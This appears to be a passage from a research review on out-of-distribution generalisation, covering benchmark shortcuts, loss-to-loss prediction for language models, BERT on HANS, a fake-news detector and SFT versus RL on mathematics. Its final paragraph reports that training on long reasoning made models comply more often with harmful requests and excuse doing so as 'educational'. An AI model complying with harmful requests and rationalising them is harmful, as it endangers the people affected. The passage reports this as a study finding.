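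In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. But a weak negative correlation doesn't imply that the best model comes last, and even where it does, its disadvantage may come from a much smaller group of images.

### What the selected images have in common

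A hospital would want to know which patients a reversal affects. Salaudeen and colleagues report that X-ray models that performed better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest area. As evidence, they compare the selected subset with the full test set. The "Pleural Other" label, for example, applies to 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. They also found statistically significant differences in sex, race and the presence of medical devices.

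These differences are a starting point, but a seven-point difference in one label leaves most of the selection unexplained. Plotting in-distribution accuracy against accuracy on all patients with a given condition would be a more direct test. It would also show whether a hospital should expect the same problem in future patients.

Examples of the selected wildlife images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out include well-centred bobcats in daylight. The team also asked language and vision models to describe what distinguished the selected images. For wildlife, the answers included plausible features such as frost, motion blur and glare. For VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, they included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers consider these descriptions inconsistent and point out that people may not be able to see or name some of the features that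 networks use.

OODSelect's subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random subsets would, even though the search chose each one independently. This shows that OODSelect repeatedly selects the same images, but not that those images share a spurious feature, since a search that collected mislabelled images would be just as consistent.

### When a benchmark can reveal a shortcut

OODSelect grew out of an argument about entire benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark can test robustness to spurious features only if relying on those features lowers accuracy on the OOD data. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, this requires the link between the spurious feature and the label to either reverse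 or become much weaker relative to the noise.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a network trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube can score well and still miss patients without one, who most need a diagnosis.

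Some invented numbers show how weak the link has to become. Suppose the lungs alone allow 80% accuracy at any hospital. At the training hospital, the tube gives the right answer for 90% of patients, and at a new hospital for q%. If a model follows the tube on a random share w of the images and the lungs on the rest, then

ID accuracy = 80 + 10w

OOD accuracy = 80 + (q − 80)w.

If q is 85, the tube has become less reliable, but a model that relies on it entirely still beats one that ignores it, by 85% to 80%. Across models with different values of w, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy, so models that rely more on the shortcut score higher on the benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified. If q is 70, OOD accuracy falls by one point for every point gained in ID accuracy. If q is 10, the link has reversed, and OOD accuracy falls by seven points for every point gained.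 The model that reads the lungs scores higher on the benchmark only in these last two cases.

Salaudeen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. But a benchmark can also lack this pattern for other reasons, such as too many near-identical test images, so its absence doesn't prove that the benchmark is a good test of shortcuts.

The line can also rise despite a harmful shortcut if the models differ in other ways. In the example, they differ only in how much they use the tube. Real models also differ in how well they read lungs, and reading lungs better improves accuracy at both hospitals, which can outweigh the harm from the shortcut. The line then depends on which models are compared as well as on the shift, so an audit based on it could reject some benchmarks that do penalise shortcuts.

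One remedy is to use the OODSelect subsets as test sets, and Salaudeen and colleagues have released them for this purpose. A score on such a subset is hard to interpret alone, because the search picked images that models with high ID accuracy tend to get wrong. In the opening example, the weakest model would have the highest accuracy on the infrared images. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore recommend methods that improve accuracy on both the subset and the full test set. They also recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the relationship between features and labels, because then nobody has to choose the test images by looking at the models' errors.

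### When the source of a text predicts its label

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a reversal in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. They studied text classifiers trained on data from two sources. For instance, one clinic might contribute mainly notes chosen for mentioning drug abuse, and another ordinary notes. A network can then learn to recognise each clinic's style and use it to guess the label. If the first clinic later sends ordinary notes too, that guess will often be wrong.

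They measured the link between source and label by

log α = log [P(positive | source 1) / P(positive | source 2)].

In training, log α was −0.6, a ratio of about one to four in base 10. Since half of all the texts were positive and half came from each source, about 20% of the texts from source 1 and 80% of those from source 2 were positive. The ID test kept these proportions and the OOD test swapped them, but the overall shares of positive texts and of each source stayed the same.

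They trained networks with ERM on three tasks: finding mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting patients' deaths from notes, and detecting hate speech. Across five random seeds per task, ID and OOD worst-group accuracy were not strongly correlated. Networks with similar ID scores had quite different OOD scores, as in the vertical patterns that Wenzel and colleagues saw.

Five seeds with the same settings are too few to rule out a relationship, especially if their ID scores are close together. But the result does show that picking the seed with the best ID score does not reliably improve the OOD score. Even with access to the OOD scores, Tan and colleagues also found no stopping point in training at which OOD performance came close to ID performance.

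The strength of the link in the test data was a much better predictor. As log α in the test data varied from −1 to 1, it explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three tasks. If the groups are the two sources, this is largely arithmetic, because the average changes with the mixture, as it did with the infrared images. For example, a network that correctly classifies 90% of the negative texts from source 1 and 50% of the positive ones would have an accuracy of 82% on that source if 20% of the texts were positive. If 80% were positive, its accuracy would be 58%, although it would be no worse on either kind of text.

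Tan and colleagues then compared ERM with other training methods. Upsampling repeats examples from rare combinations of source and label, and downsampling discards examples from common ones. Both stop the source from predicting the label in training. LISA mixes pairs of training examples chosen to weaken this link.

| OOD worst-group accuracy | ERM | Upsampling | Downsampling | LISA | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
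| Drug abuse | 83% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 85% |
| Death | 37% | 47% | 47% | 42% | 36% |
| Hate speech | 51% | 58% | 61% | 56% | 52% |
| Average | 57% | 64% | 65% | 62% | 57% |

Downsampling had the highest average of all the methods compared, even though it trains on less data. Most of the specialised algorithms gained little over ERM. The results were similar when the label was linked to an attribute such as sex, race or genre instead of the source.

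Balancing requires knowing the source of every training text. Tan and colleagues tested it with only two sources and two labels, and with hundreds of categories, some of them rare, downsampling could leave very little data. They also recommend testing a classifier on artificial mixtures with different values of α before using it, because a steep drop in accuracy reveals a dependence on the source that the ID score doesn't show.

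## Language models: training loss, test loss and shortcuts

Tan and colleagues trained their classifiers on text from two sources. A large language model is trained on billions of web pages, books and code files, so it is hard to say which text lies outside its training distribution. It is also trained to predict the next token rather than to assign a label, so it has no ID accuracy in the usual sense. Researchers therefore compare losses, where lower is better. They measure a model's loss on one body of text and on another text or a set of exam questions, then plot one loss against the other.

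### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some of them all code and others with almost none. The 528 models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and shared one architecture and training recipe. For multiple-choice questions, the team measured the loss on the correct answer, with the question as context. For a given training set, the losses followed a curve of the form

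L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

L_x is a model's loss on the first text, and L_y is its loss on the second text or task. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses this kind of model could reach on each with unlimited size and unlimited data from the same training distribution. K scales the curve, and κ controls how it bends, with κ = 1 giving a straight line.

Suppose K is 1 and E_x is 2. With κ = 1.5, lowering L_x from 3.0 to 2.8 lowers L_y by 0.28, but lowering it from 2.4 to 2.2 lowers L_y by only 0.16. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found such diminishing returns when models trained on English text had to predict code. With κ = 0.7, the same two reductions in L_x lower L_y by 0.14 and 0.20. Exam-style tasks usually showed increasing returns like these.

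The curves also predicted the losses of models with 3.3 billion parameters, which were trained with 20 times as much compute as the largest models used to fit them. The predictions were noisier for some tasks than for others. The team also predicted how a large model would perform after training on a new dataset, using eight small models trained on that dataset and existing runs on another. The average error was 1.6% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and 10.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

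### Training data sets the curve

Studying one architecture and one training recipe can't show what determines the curve. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula to more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which instead carry a running summary of the text from token to token. They also included public GPT, Llama and Mamba models with up to 20 billion parameters.

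For each configuration, they estimated E_x and E_y from how loss falls with model size and training data, then fitted K and κ. Next, they changed one factor, trained new models, and checked whether their losses fell on the old curve. To compare tokenisers, which split text into tokens of different lengths, they converted losses to bits per byte of text. The table gives the area between the old and new curves, over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte.

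| Factor | What they varied | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, The Pile | 0.22 |
| Tokeniser | vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |
| Architecture | Llama, Mamba, GPT | 0.02 |
| Model size | width and depth, 59 to 420 million parameters | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | step size and its schedule, weight decay | 0.02 |

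Averaged over the interval, the gap is 0.11 bits per byte for data and at most 0.01 for anything else. Even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

The optimiser result covers only AdamW with different settings. The team also tried plain Adam, but left those runs out because most did not converge. The result therefore doesn't show whether switching to SGD or Muon would move a model off the curve, as the choice of optimiser seemed to do on CivilComments. In the tokeniser comparison, some public models were exceptions and lay clearly off the curve, possibly because they use the same weights for reading and predicting tokens.

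### What a lower training loss buys

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared individual models after about eight billion tokens of training. The next table gives losses for their largest Llama and Mamba models. The third column, the loss on new text from the model's own training set, is the closest measure here to an ID score.

| Training data | Network | Own text | Average, five bodies of text | Average, five tasks |
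|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

With the training data fixed, these results support the line reading, although the relationship is a curve rather than a line. Two very different architectures with the same loss on their own text have nearly the same loss on the tasks. On FineWeb-Edu, however, Mamba's task loss is 0.16 lower than Llama's, and a smaller pair of models differs by 0.18 in the same direction, so architecture may have a small separate effect there.

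Models trained on different data can have the same average loss on text but different losses on tasks. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have almost the same average loss over the five bodies of text, but their average task losses differ by 0.87. About two-thirds of that difference comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, on which the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.14 and the C4 model 5.04. The FineWeb-Edu model's advantage on MMLU is unsurprising, because FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages chosen for their educational content. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, so which training set is better depends on the task.

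Gains in training loss don't always carry over, despite the tight curves. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on their own text, yet their task loss is about 0.8 higher than that of the FineWeb-Edu Mamba. Part of the reason is that some text is easier to predict, so losses on different datasets aren't directly comparable. Even with fixed data, the curve may be nearly flat. A developer who keeps improving a model on English prose will eventually gain almost nothing on code, and a better architecture or longer training can't bring the loss below a floor, E_y. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that this floor was often well above the loss that training directly on the target text could reach, even for datasets that seem similar.

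A lower loss on the correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the model picks it, because the wrong answers may become more probable too. The formula fitted Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, although the model's accuracy never rose above chance.

A model's choices between answers can be much less stable during training than its loss. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares checkpoints on tests where a memorised pattern can lead to the wrong answer. Accuracy on one dataset was usually only weakly correlated with accuracy on another, so a checkpoint that followed the pattern in one set of film reviews did not necessarily do so in another. The correlation was higher for larger models. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model did not remove this instability.

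### A hundred copies of BERT

Models fine-tuned for one narrow task can differ in the same way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pre-trained language model, 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training data, MNLI, contain a shortcut: if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second. The OOD test, HANS, contains sentence pairs for which this rule and two similar ones fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

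| Test | Lowest of 100 | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, new examples | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word-overlap rule correct | 93% | 98% |
| HANS, word-overlap rule wrong | 5% | 55% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |
| – extra phrase after the subject | 4% | 76% |
| – passive turned into active | 0% | 4% |

Guessing would give 50% on HANS, while a network that always follows the rule gets 0% on examples where the rule is wrong. The lowest scores therefore indicate a consistent shortcut rather than guessing. The 100 networks made similar predictions on MNLI, where two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

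This is strong evidence against the nothing-else reading. The networks shared the same architecture, data and pre-trained weights, and their ID accuracies were within 1.2 points of each other, but some handled swapped subjects far better than others. These results can't be used to test the direction reading, because the ID accuracies hardly vary. McCoy and colleagues suggest underspecification as the cause, which others later proposed for Camelyon17 too.

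HANS also makes the variation easy to see. Accuracy was fairly consistent in five of its six main categories. If the categories are equally large, a 50-point swing in one changes the overall score by only about eight points.

HANS is still hard for larger models. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples from MNLI or a similar dataset. The best average accuracy on HANS was 66.7%, from a model with 98.0% in-distribution accuracy.

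They also tested whether effective robustness on one OOD test predicts effective robustness on another, by measuring it on each test at many points in training and correlating the results between tests. The correlations were positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change with the model. Bigger models did not show a clearer pattern. Effective robustness on one test is therefore weak evidence of effective robustness on another, at least for this task and with so few training examples.

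### A fake-news detector with near-perfect validation scores

A more capable network may even learn a shortcut more thoroughly. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. All the real ones come from the Reuters news agency and the fake ones from other outlets, so a classifier can succeed by recognising Reuters house style. No topic label appears in both classes, so the topic labels alone also separate them perfectly.

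Verma removed the topic labels, the agency's name and duplicate articles, then compared a linear classifier based on word counts with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Verma tested both on randomly held-out articles, on later articles, and on topics absent from training. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the classifier flags.

| Test | Linear classifier, F1 | DistilBERT, F1 |
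|---|---|---|
| Random articles | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| Later articles | 0.977 | 0.992 |
| New topics | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| New topics, with 46% fake articles | 0.943 | 0.689 |

Averaged over five random seeds, DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9999 on validation data from familiar topics but 0.26 on new topics, where flagging every article as fake would score 0.21.

Much of this collapse comes from the smaller share of fake articles and the cut-off for flagging them. Only 12% of the articles on new topics are fake, compared with 46% in the random test, so each wrongly flagged real article lowers the score more. With the best possible cut-off, DistilBERT would reach 0.80 and the linear classifier 0.89, but choosing that cut-off would require labelled articles on the new topics.

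DistilBERT also became worse at ranking fake articles above real ones. Average precision, which summarises the ranking over all cut-offs, fell by 12.9 points for DistilBERT and 5.2 for the linear classifier. Average precision also tends to fall when fake articles become rarer, though Verma treats these drops as independent of the class balance. The probability that a random fake article ranks above a random real one is a fairer measure, and it fell by 3.5 points for DistilBERT and 1.2 for the linear classifier. DistilBERT therefore still declined more, but by less than the F1 scores suggest.

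The classifier that was more accurate on familiar topics was therefore less accurate on new ones, contrary to the direction reading. It was still more accurate on later articles. House style changes little over two years, so the shortcut still works on them. The new topics also differ from the familiar ones in their outlets and dates. Verma tried only one transformer and did not tune its settings, so the reversal may not hold for other networks.

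Neither classifier learned much about telling true texts from false ones. After training on the whole collection, both ranked short political statements from another dataset, LIAR, barely better than chance. The difference in length between these statements and the training texts may explain part of the failure.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics

After pre-training, developers train language models further, for example to solve mathematical problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce written solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts its own solutions and receives a reward for correct answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) traces the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" to experiments from 2025, in which SFT steadily lowered OOD performance on a number game and navigation tasks. Later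 results conflict. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), for example, reports that SFT can match or beat RL on OOD tasks with suitable training data.

The most informative comparison of RL and SFT is in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on one set of mathematical problems. For SFT, they first used one correct solution per problem, written by either a larger model or the RL-trained model. They tested ID on five sets of mathematical problems and OOD on twelve other tasks, including science, planning and Chinese exams. RL raised the ID average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the OOD average from 33.8 to 43.8.

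The table averages scores on the five OOD tasks they report in their main comparison. The last column leaves out MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question.

| Training | ID, mathematics | OOD, five tasks | OOD, without MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| RL | 50.9 | 43.4 | 42.9 |
| SFT, larger model's solutions | 50.3 | 31.6 | 39.3 |
| SFT, RL model's solutions | 51.3 | 37.8 | 42.5 |
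| SFT, 70% RL model's, 30% larger model's | 51.9 | 39.4 | 43.9 |

RL and SFT thus reached about the same ID score, but SFT had lower OOD scores. Much of the difference comes from MMLU-Pro, where SFT on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1 and RL scored 45.7. Guessing would give about 10, so the low score is probably due to answers in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. On the other four tasks, the best mixture is slightly ahead of RL.

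The first comparison also gave RL more data, with eight attempts per problem to SFT's one solution. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct attempts as RL, about 39,000, it came close to RL on the full set of OOD tasks. When they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match RL's total, SFT performed as well as RL. Incorrect attempts may help because many of their steps are still correct. SFT did better than RL when it was trained on the same total number of attempts, with 90% from the RL model and 10% from a larger model.

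This counts against the slogan, but SFT does not remove the need for RL here, because most of the best training data came from a model already trained with RL. Hou and colleagues also compared several data mixtures by their scores on the test tasks, which somewhat inflates the best mixture's lead.

They suggest that more attempts help by covering rare solution methods. A language model identified 138 methods in the training solutions. Larger training sets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on these sets used those methods more often to answer questions outside mathematics. For a simplified transformer, they prove that SFT can match RL on OOD problems when the training data covers the required methods well, but that the SFT model answers correctly at most half the time when those methods are too rare in the data.

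Training data and training length also matter within SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 20,000 examples of different kinds. "Long reasoning" means solutions that include false starts and checks.

| Training data | Mathematics (ID) | Code | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
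| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Short solutions by people, mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Short solutions by a model | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Number game, long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

The rows have the same order for mathematics, code and science, which is consistent with the direction reading, but a different order for instruction following. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the orders for code and science only roughly match the order for mathematics.

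The choice of ID test also matters, because an easy test can miss most of a benefit. With the number of training steps fixed, Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 examples with one pass through 20,000. Repetition raised scores by only 2.0 points on the mathematics test in the table, where they were already above 90%, but by 13.7 points on harder competition problems and 13.1 points on science.

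OOD scores often fell early in training, then recovered and passed their starting level, while mathematics scores recovered sooner or rose from the start. A short run can therefore make SFT look worse on OOD tasks than it is. Safety did not follow this pattern. Training on long mathematical reasoning made all three tested models more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the same problems with short solutions had a much smaller effect. After training on long reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model justified complying, for instance by calling the request educational, in 67.3% of its responses, up from 6.3%.
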